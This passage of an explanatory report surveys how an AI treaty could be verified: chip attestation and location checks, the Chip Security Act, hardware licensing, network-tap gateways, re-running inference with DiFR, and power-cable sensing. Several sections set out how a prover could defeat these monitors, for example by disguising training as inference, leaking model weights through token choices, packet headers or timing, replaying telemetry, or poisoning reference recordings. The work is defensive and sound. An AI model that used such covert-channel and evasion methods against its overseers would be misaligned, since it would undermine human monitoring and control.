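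The layers based on people need little new technology, and states could start them soonest. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in cases of financial misconduct. Three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' cash. Those whistleblowers had their government's support, but someone who reveals a treaty violation by their own government may face prison or worse. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum and setting up reporting channels that can survive intense state surveillance.

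The three technical layers are further off. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect states could get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers still need tests that detect code or data designed to defeat a re-run, good estimates of how much power a declared job should use, and the taps, sensors, tamper-proof cases and trusted clusters themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA could fund the research, and that companies and institutes could run pilot projects. Other teams would then try to break the results.

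Their published list of selected research problems has no entries for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence, which they say is partly because the research was unclassified. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well intelligence agencies could find a hidden data centre, although any estimate for the whole system depends heavily on that ability.

A full set of layers would also give its operators great power. It could expose secrets, slow innovation or let whoever controls the system shut down a rival's chips. Besides confining the system to very large projects, Baker and colleagues propose inspecting the monitoring devices carefully and requiring several parties to approve any action that disables chips.

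### How much the four reports agree

| Report | How soon verification could work | Access it needs | Research that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Soon for satellites, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers; possibly several years for methods built into chips | None for five methods, visits for three, agreed chip designs for two | Chip tracking and reporting; the link between energy use and training |
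| Scher and Thiergart | Under a year for counting chips and limiting connections; one to six years for most technical methods | Inspectors inside data centres, with less access as the technology improves | Secure devices beside chips; a trusted data centre; chips that can only do inference |
| Harack and colleagues | Now for joint projects; within about five years for rules on data centres | Inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware; a neutral data centre | Network equipment; the security of existing chips; a plan for the neutral site |
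| Baker and colleagues | Soon for layers based on people; after substantial research for the other three | Contact with staff; monitoring devices or secure chips in data centres | Tests that expose faked work; taps and sensors; trusted clusters |

Governments could evidently begin with people, inspections and intelligence, and add technical checks later. The four reports' agreement on this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the four groups were not working separately. Aaron Scher, who wrote most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report, also co-wrote the Oxford one. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports from July 2025. Scher and Thiergart thank Harack, Baker, two of Baker's co-authors and two of Wasil's. Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with two of their suggestions, including regular interviews with staff.

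They also share ideas and evidence. Scher and Thiergart cite the RAND report repeatedly, months before its publication. At least three of the four build on Shavit's proposals for chip logs or re-running, so if nobody can make re-running secure against a state, an important method in all three fails. The Oxford report and Scher and Thiergart's cite the same 2017 study to support the claim that better verification helps to make treaties possible. That study, of the 1987 missile treaty, came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory.

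This overlap is normal in a small field, and it probably helped the researchers correct each other's mistakes. But agreement among people who have read each other's drafts is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations, so their disagreements deserve more attention. Besides the dispute about electricity, they differ over how much a treaty can rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews as two full layers. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based methods are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, and recommend them mainly as a parallel check. That caution seems justified, because Baker and colleagues also rate the effectiveness of both layers as unclear.

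The later three reports all rely on a data centre or cluster that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues expect the parties to build and secure it together. If they start only after signing, and Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to six years is right, the treaty could be in force for years before its most important checks can begin.

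## Verification built into AI chips

Every operation in a training run happens on a chip, so a record made there would be more direct evidence than an electricity bill or a satellite photograph. AI chips already on sale can help prove what software they are running and roughly where they are. The US Congress wants to use location verification against smuggling, and Nvidia has started to require some customers to use it. Researchers have also designed chips that could do much more to help verify a treaty, but a new design takes at least two years to reach most of the world's computing power.

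### What a chip can sign

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted AI chips to have secure enclaves, which seal off a program and its data. The general name for these is *trusted execution environments*. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now all ship something of the kind, as Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in her joint Center for Humane Technology interview with Fist. The hardware can calculate a hash of exactly what ran in the protected area and sign it with a key stored on the chip.

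Nvidia's own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation for a narrower purpose. Nvidia describes the steps:

1. A small program on the server asks the chip for measurements of its current state.
2. The chip signs the measurements, using a certificate that leads back to Nvidia.
3. An Nvidia server compares them with reference values that the company recorded when it built the firmware.
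4. The service reports a pass or a fail to the chip's owner.

A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware or settings. It doesn't show whether the chip was used to train a model or to serve customers. To show that, the signed statement would have to cover the program and the model too, as in Egan's description. A developer could then prove that a certain chip ran a certain inference program on a model with a certain hash. If the verifier had already inspected the program, it would know what kind of work the chip did without seeing the weights.

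Egan says today's chips let a willing user prove a positive claim. The reference rule also requires proving a negative claim, that there was no undeclared training run. Signed records of declared work can't prove this, because an owner could run approved work in the protected area, have the chip sign for it, and then switch off the protection and do something else.

In the bookkeeping from the first section, attestation increases V, the operations the verifier has confirmed, but doesn't account for the rest of K. If each of 100,000 chips does attested work for 22 hours a day, the other two hours add up to about 2.6 × 10^25 operations over 90 days, easily enough to hide a run of 10^25. To account for those hours, the chips would have to keep records continuously, as in Shavit's design, and the treaty would have to treat unexplained hours as suspicious. The treaty would also need his register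 of chips.

Cloud companies also have evidence from *telemetry*, information about how hard a chip is working and how much power it uses. Egan says that in early research, telemetry alone has been enough to distinguish training from inference. Those results would be more useful for a treaty if they held up when the operator tried to disguise one as the other.

### How a delayed reply limits where a chip can be

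Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message puts a limit on its distance. In the usual scheme, a *landmark server* at a known location sends the chip a number it could not have predicted. The chip signs the number and sends it back. If the round trip takes time t, and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d can be at most

d = ct/2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. A signal can therefore cover at most about 3,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, so the chip must be within about 1,500 km of the server. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use 1,500 km, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

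Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because even light would need 17 milliseconds to get there and back. Reply times to servers in other places would each limit the chip's location to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

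The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out, added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. But ordinary delays have the same effect. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit, so an honest owner with a slow connection may be unable to show which country its chips are in unless a server is nearby.

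*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares several ways of locating chips and finds methods based on signal delay the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chip.

The delay shows where the reply came from, but only the signature connects the reply to a particular chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, which would let another computer answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising each chip by physical characteristics of the hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. That is promising, but the tests would have to be much larger before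 anyone could apply the result to millions of chips.

Location checks also work only when the chip is online, and a secret project would have good reason to keep its chips disconnected. A treaty could require an inspection whenever a registered chip stopped responding. Fist puts the world's stock at about 20 million AI chips and estimates that 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that they are all where they should be. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year, so 10,000 would be a large but not unreasonable number.

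Inspecting a sample of chips would not guarantee that all of them are accounted for. If about 4,600 of 20 million chips were misplaced, then by the sampling formula in Shavit's design, inspectors checking 10,000 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. At the speed assumed earlier, 4,600 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two months. Frequent automatic location checks would let inspectors concentrate on chips that had stopped responding.

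### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Chip location attracts money and political attention mainly because of the effort to keep American chips out of China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on. The shipments range from a handful to 10,000 chips. The largest would also matter for the reference rule, since 10,000 chips can perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

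The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to track their chips. Under the original Senate text (US Congress), the Commerce Department would have to require location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) allows a year and leaves the method more open, calling for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The bill accepts site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals were the cheapest of these, and *MIT Technology Review* considers them the hardest to evade.

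A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster admits that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

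Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than Foster's recollection. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that customers could use to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, a few days before its chief executive testified to Congress, it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to use the tool if they were outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from signal delay and other readings from the server. So some form of tracking is clearly feasible when the customer cooperates.

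The tool's reach is still small. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5 per cent of the stock Fist describes. Attestation works only on the two newest chip generations the service supports, which excludes the H100. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

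By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland, citing unnamed people, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

The Act would give the Commerce Department a mandate and a deadline for locating exported chips, which is more than any office has had for AI verification as a whole. But it covers only chips that leave the United States. China would learn nothing from it about American data centres, and neither side would learn about chips that Chinese firms make for their own market. A treaty register would have to cover all of these, and both governments would have to be able to check the entries.

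### Chips that could enforce a rule

In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS, that each AI chip have a security module that could attest to the chip's state and, under some policies, stop it from working without a valid licence. They pointed out that many chips already had much of the necessary technology. Phones, for example, use similar features to block unauthorised software. The features would still need hardening to withstand an owner trying to defeat them.

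A RAND working paper from the same month, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examined two specific additions. Its lead author was Gabriel Kulp, who later worked on the six layers with Baker. With *offline licensing*, a chip is licensed to perform a certain amount of computation and then needs a new licence. With a *fixed set*, a chip can communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, so nobody can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. Scher and Thiergart's pods do something similar with network equipment and inspectors. The RAND team focused mainly on export controls and hoped that chips with these features could be sold to buyers who would otherwise be refused.

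Licensing would suit the reference rule if the licences were short enough. If someone diverted 10,000 chips just after each had received a licence for a month of work, they could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP before the licences ran out. With week-long licences, they would get to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even shorter licences would further limit the diverted computing, but an honest data centre would also have to stop work sooner if the licensing office is late issuing renewals.

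*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could verify how a cluster is connected and, where regulations authorise it, limit its size. It also suggests that honest owners could use location reports to show that they had not passed their chips to a forbidden buyer.

In June 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple published the most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would have a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, to check the chip's activity against a set of rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour in a companion paper, data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could therefore count the operations in a training run and stop the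 run at a limit, or confirm that the developer had carried out a required test.

"Flexible" means that the rules could change without new hardware, which is sensible because a fixed compute threshold quickly goes out of date. It also means that the procedure for changing the rules matters as much as the processor, since a state would be unlikely to install such chips if its rival could change the rules on its own.

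These publications contain designs and analysis, but none came with a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne thought the technology could be developed by 2027.

### Two years from a finished design

According to Fist, a chipmaker has to fix a chip's design about a year before manufacturing the first one, and factories then need at least another year to make enough of the new chips to account for most of the world's compute. A change to the hardware would therefore take at least two years from the time a design is ready.

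He says many people at the leading AI companies expect AI that can design and build its own successor within 18 months. If they are right, the first chips of the new design would have been in production for about six months by then. Plenty of forecasters expect slower progress, but the two-year figure is based on how the industry works and is much harder to dispute.

Concentration in the industry helps the new design to spread, because few companies would have to be persuaded to adopt it. Fist estimates that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those. The factories would still need a year to produce the new design.

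It would also not be enough for the reference rule if only a majority of chips had the new feature. Suppose the stock of 20 million chips doubles every year and every chip made from the second year onwards has the feature. After two years there would be 80 million chips, and half would lack it. One per cent of these old chips, or 400,000, could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. A treaty that relied on new chips would therefore have to wait until owners retired most of the old ones, unless there was another way to monitor them.

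For a system needed within a year, Fist would combine the security features on existing chips with what he jokingly calls "low IQ options", chiefly human inspections. He thinks this could work, but would be "extremely brittle" against someone prepared to tamper with the chips. He also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by verifying each other's claims about a test data centre, since both have large budgets and say they want the option of slowing down. Such a trial would uncover practical problems early, but would be weak evidence of whether the system could resist a government.

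### Objections from industry and over surveillance

The chip industry's worries about cost are reasonable. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Chip Security Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs. A sales executive at a server company told Martin that the latest American export rules were already delaying honest customers in Malaysia who had passed every check. He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

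Fist and Egan describe much the same bargain. Under what Fist calls *conditional export controls*, the government would approve sales to more countries if the chips could verify their location. Egan expects this to also save the government money on enforcement. The argument works well for a company that wants to sell more chips, but a state deciding whether to accept limits on its own AI projects has different concerns, and better access to American chips may not outweigh them.

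Nvidia's best-known objection is that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's function. That is a good answer about this bill, but Foster plans to introduce another next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. The fear that tracking will lead to control therefore has some basis.

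On privacy, the Heritage Foundation argues that a delay check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. This is true of the basic method, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are, how much power they use and what errors occur. Nvidia has published the code of the program that gathers this information, so customers can see what it sends. That may be enough for an ordinary cloud company, but a tool that reported only location would suit rival governments better.

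### Chips in the hands of a state

A chip's owner often has it for years, and a state that owns one can assign its best engineers to tamper with it. Egan calls tamper-proofing "notoriously hard" and thinks it will take well over a year to make these mechanisms robust against such an adversary. Security researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the secure enclaves of commercial processors, so governments cannot yet rely on a signed statement from a chip to settle a dispute.

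Supporters of the Chip Security Act have a fair reply on smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need considerably more research. It argues that software checks would still be a cheap deterrent, because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Smugglers care about costs, but a government that believes a secret training run could decide its future might be willing to pay to defeat the checks on every chip in the building. Once its engineers had a reliable technique, they could also repeat it on more chips with much less effort.

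The other difficulty is that one side would be relying on chips that the other side's companies designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator claimed American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The claim was poorly supported, and Nvidia has since stated that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, but Chinese officials cannot easily confirm this. Nvidia's attestation service also relies on an Nvidia server to determine whether a chip passes, and the American government could pressure Nvidia. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chip that a Chinese company vouched for.

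Publishing the guarantee processor's design would help, since both sides' engineers could study it. They would still need to know that the factory had followed the design, the same difficulty that Harack and colleagues found with the neutral data centre. A simpler device, made with older technology and installed beside the chips, would be easier for both sides to inspect and could be added to chips already in use.

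## Devices added to data centres, and the groups building them

Engineers can add monitoring devices to existing data centres without waiting for a new generation of chips. By mid-April 2026, about 40 people had met in Berkeley, California, for a two-day workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, and had mostly agreed on what to build first. Cankaya does not give the workshop's exact dates in a report that appeared the following week and was online by 17 April.

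The participants came from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits. Those Cankaya names include James Petrie, lead author of the guarantee processor proposal, and Jonathan Happel of TamperSec, which works on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. So people who had tried to build verification into the hardware also helped to plan devices that sit outside it.

Cankaya calls AI verification "an orphaned problem", one that many influential people can notice and have the power to get solved, but that none of them acts on. According to Cankaya, the field had lacked people who would meet, agree on the next steps and the most important challenges, and decide who does what. The workshop made more progress on meeting and agreeing than on dividing up the work. Participants mostly agreed on a minimum first product, but they were still working out roadmaps for demonstrations, and Cankaya mentions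 no organisation that took responsibility for the whole outcome with a budget and a deadline. When a reader asked whether somebody should found a startup, Cankaya welcomed the idea, as long as the technology was open source, and suggested a philanthropically funded non-profit as an alternative.

The participants also found that mainland China had essentially no research community for treaty verification. This is a serious gap because Chinese engineers would have to examine the devices before their government could rely on them.

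Wider interest in the technical methods was growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, hosted the event, which covered methods including recomputation and physical sensors.

### From a declaration to a result

The Berkeley plan closely resembles the scheme that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a detailed design for the main device, a gateway that contains network taps. The whole process would work like this:

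1. The prover declares what its chips are doing, for example serving a particular model to customers.
2. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway, which calculates hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to send the matching data to a sealed *verification cluster*.
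4. The cluster confirms that the data fit the hashes, re-runs the declared work on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs.
5. Only a narrow result leaves the cluster, such as a statement that the sample was genuine and complied with the rule.

A small random sample is enough, as with Shavit's chip inspections. If the prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misreported record.

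The gateway is meant to stop the prover from getting the results of a secret training run out of the data centre, though it would not stop the run itself. Weights leaving the building would produce hashes that the prover could not explain. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the wires between chips, which could capture the numbers that chips exchange during a computation.

A prover could try to hide the weights in ordinary-looking traffic by encoding them in packet header fields, such as port numbers, or in the pauses between packets. The gateway therefore overwrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely, holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

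### Why the design trusts neither side's chips

The verifier worries that the prover will make the gateway produce false hashes, while the prover worries that the verifier will use it to steal secrets. A processor that both sides trusted would solve this, but neither could be sure that a finished chip was trustworthy.

The design instead lets each side watch what the other side's equipment sends. A *passive optical splitter* is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre into two identical copies, and it has no processor to sabotage. The prover uses one to copy everything that goes to the verifier, and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else is in the message. The prover also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the hashing processor signals through pauses. The verifier has its own splitter after that device, to confirm that the hashes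 come through unchanged.

Some header fields have to be unpredictable, or outside hackers could hijack the connections. If either side chose the values alone, it could use them to send a message. Both sides therefore commit to random numbers, then reveal and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly.

The verification cluster is harder to secure because it handles the prover's actual data. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that it could use the same kind of chips as the prover, with similar taps controlling everything that enters or leaves. A sabotaged chip in the cluster could not then leak that data. The verifier would also need to know that the chips were not reporting false matches. The paper leaves the procedure for re-running work to other researchers.

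Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They say the design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already built header-scrubbing equipment that works at the higher speed, so the gap is less worrying than it looks. However, nobody has tested the parts in combination.

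### Re-running inference that never repeats exactly

A model often gives different answers to the same request. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding, which depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

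A verifier therefore can't simply demand identical text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how far an output departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. At each step, a model gives every possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. Common inference software adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by a "temperature" T that controls how varied the text is, and picks the token with the highest total:

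zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

The noise comes from a starting number, the *seed*. If the prover and verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, so only rounding can make honest copies disagree. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. If the prover reports token *a* and the verifier's copy prefers *b*, the difference is

δ = z_b − z_a.

δ is zero when the tokens match, small when two tokens were almost tied, and large when the reported token was never close to being chosen. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

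Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method could detect almost perfectly within 300 tokens that a provider had compressed the model's weights to four-bit numbers to save money. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, compressing the model's working memory.

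The method was weaker when Karvonen and colleagues counted output from a mixture of older and newer Nvidia chips as honest. For the largest model, the standard score then could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When both sides used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the difference. A verification cluster should therefore match the prover's equipment as closely as possible, which means buying new equipment whenever the prover does.

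The checks take little computation. The prover does no extra work, and the verifier can process a finished text all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. Re-running 1 per cent of a data centre's output would therefore take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computing time that produced all of it. By contrast, a zero-knowledge proof for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 100 alarms in every 10,000 honest batches, so a verifier would have to respond to an alarm by re-running more tokens rather than by making an accusation.

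A second version of DiFR compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect four-bit compression of the model. It is less suitable for a treaty on its own, because it doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A prover could write any message, run it through the model and produce valid snapshots.

Even the first version lets a prover hide some messages by passing off deliberate choices between nearly tied tokens as rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from work by Rinberg and colleagues, that these choices could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Without any re-running, a prover with full control of the text could hide up to 17 bits per token and send out the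 same model in about 20 minutes.

Software that repeats inference exactly would largely close this channel. Cankaya and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released such software with its V4 model in April 2026 and reported little loss of speed. The prover would also have to log details such as which requests the chips processed together.

Karvonen and colleagues were mainly concerned with customers who want to know they are getting the model they paid for. Their method can show that declared outputs came from the declared model, but not that the chips did nothing else.

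### What a power cable reveals

Electricity readings can help with that, because chips use power for undeclared work too. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training stands out largely because the chip's power use dips briefly at each weight update.

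They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth disguise trains only a small add-on to the model, with stretches of real inference in between. The detector caught 48 to 88 per cent of these cases, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule that looks for the power dip.

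Rahman and Tajdari, whose work Gargiulo and Kulp discuss, used the chip's own telemetry instead. They reached 98 per cent accuracy on average across many disguises, but only 43 per cent against the hardest. An operator that controls the software could also replay old telemetry while doing something else, which it can't do with a sensor that belongs to the verifier.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) suggests that detectors of this kind may not transfer well to new situations. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on recordings from another set-up with the same type of chip. One detector missed every sample of a training run that shared the chip with inference. The other caught the run, but also mistook all the chip's reading of customers' prompts for training. The two studies recorded and processed the current differently, which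 may explain part of the failure.

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The verifier records the chip's electrical current during the declared work in advance, and raises an alarm if the current later differs from that record. The method gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. However, an alarm only means that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless simulation.

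The prover can attack this method while the verifier is making the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the system stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore wants verifiers to witness the recordings and to test the alarm regularly with known training that resembles the hidden kind. The experiments used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

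Estimating how much computing took place is harder than recognising the type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. A cheat can do its declared work unusually efficiently and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The largest amount that the energy reading alone can't rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity C, is

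β = [h(r_high − r_low) + ΔE/C] / r_hidden.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation uses, and ΔE is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

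Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips gave a worst case of β = 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A chip that spends half its time on declared work with 16-bit numbers can spend the other half doing twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the hidden operations alone equal its entire declared capacity. A schedule built to defeat the meter hid at least 0.41.

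The estimate improves greatly if the verifier can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions. With all the restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered in place, the verifier could account for about 94 per cent of capacity (β = 0.059). Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips over 90 days required about 97 per cent. Power readings would almost be enough for that case, but only if combined with re-running.

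### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Amodo, based in Sheffield, England, was still building its inference pilot in August 2026, according to Tom Milton, who runs the company. The pilot combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes, which could help show that a chip is not storing a hidden model. Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* proposes to the government that the UK's AI Security Institute review the system and try to disguise training as inference.

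The startup Lucid Computing takes a more adversarial approach. According to Amodo, it operates a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded *red team*, a group whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This is a good arrangement because the company can't choose only tests it expects to pass. Amodo does not name the government or describe any findings.

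Both companies could profit if governments required verification. Milton admits to "talking our own book" and says suppliers could become very valuable if every AI data centre needed their technology. Published research gives some independent support for what Amodo says is possible. One of Amodo's example claims is that a data centre is serving one specific, tested model, and the DiFR experiments are good evidence that this can be verified for models of up to 30 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for a second claim, that chips are doing inference and no training, because each power-cable study used a single chip. Verifying a third, that training follows agreed code and data, depends on the methods for re-running training that followed Shavit's design.

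Amodo hosts an H200 that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all used, so it has already been useful to outside researchers. All three also reported where their methods failed, which makes their successes more credible. But their experiments tested the power sensors separately from the taps and the recomputation system. A test on a rack would show whether the parts work together at the speed of real traffic, though a rack is much smaller than the clusters a treaty would cover.

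### Encryption, buildings and undeclared work

Data centres often encrypt traffic internally as well as on its way to customers. The simplest place for the gateway is just after the point where the prover decrypts incoming data, but this leaves readable data on a wire next to a device that a rival helped to build. The Berkeley participants found that this may conflict with Security Level 5, a standard of protection against the most capable state hackers. Cankaya and colleagues would allow the gateway to hash encrypted data instead, while the prover keeps the keys so that the verification cluster can decrypt samples later. The prover could then hide messages in its choice of keys, so the two sides might have to generate those jointly as well. Cankaya and colleagues have not settled whether this would be secure enough.

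Physical security is a problem for both sides. The gateway is useful only if data can't leave any other way, but the prover owns the building. A prover who wanted to cheat could carry out a disk, or send data by radio, through the power lines or through changes in temperature. The verifier therefore has to monitor the site closely, while the prover has to make sure that the monitoring equipment can't be used for spying. The verification cluster needs similar protection, since both sides depend on it.

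Governments could practise inspections in their own data centres. Milton recalls that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets, and suggests similar exercises in British data centres.

Undeclared work inside a monitored data centre is also only partly controlled. A state might train a secret model, keep the weights there and use the model to answer a few valuable questions. The answers could be short enough to send out through a very slow channel. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that faked hardware failures alone could carry about a kilobit a day out of a 200,000-chip cluster, too little to export a model but enough for a brief message. They don't limit hidden messages going in, so the operators could also send the model new questions. Catching this would require power sensors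 or taps between the chips.

A verifier can confirm that outputs are genuine without knowing who used them, which makes reinforcement learning harder to detect. The gateway could help, because outputs for customers should appear in the outgoing traffic. If a large share never left the building, the verifier could ask whether the developer was using them for training.

Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centres from their design, so a verifier would still need chip registers, factory inspections and intelligence to find them.

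## What detailed treaty plans demand of verification

Two plans for an agreement between the United States and China try to cover hidden data centres as well as declared ones. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published Plan A, under which development would continue at a pace set by both governments. Both plans start by locating chips, but they differ greatly in how many missing chips they can tolerate.

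### MIRI's draft agreement

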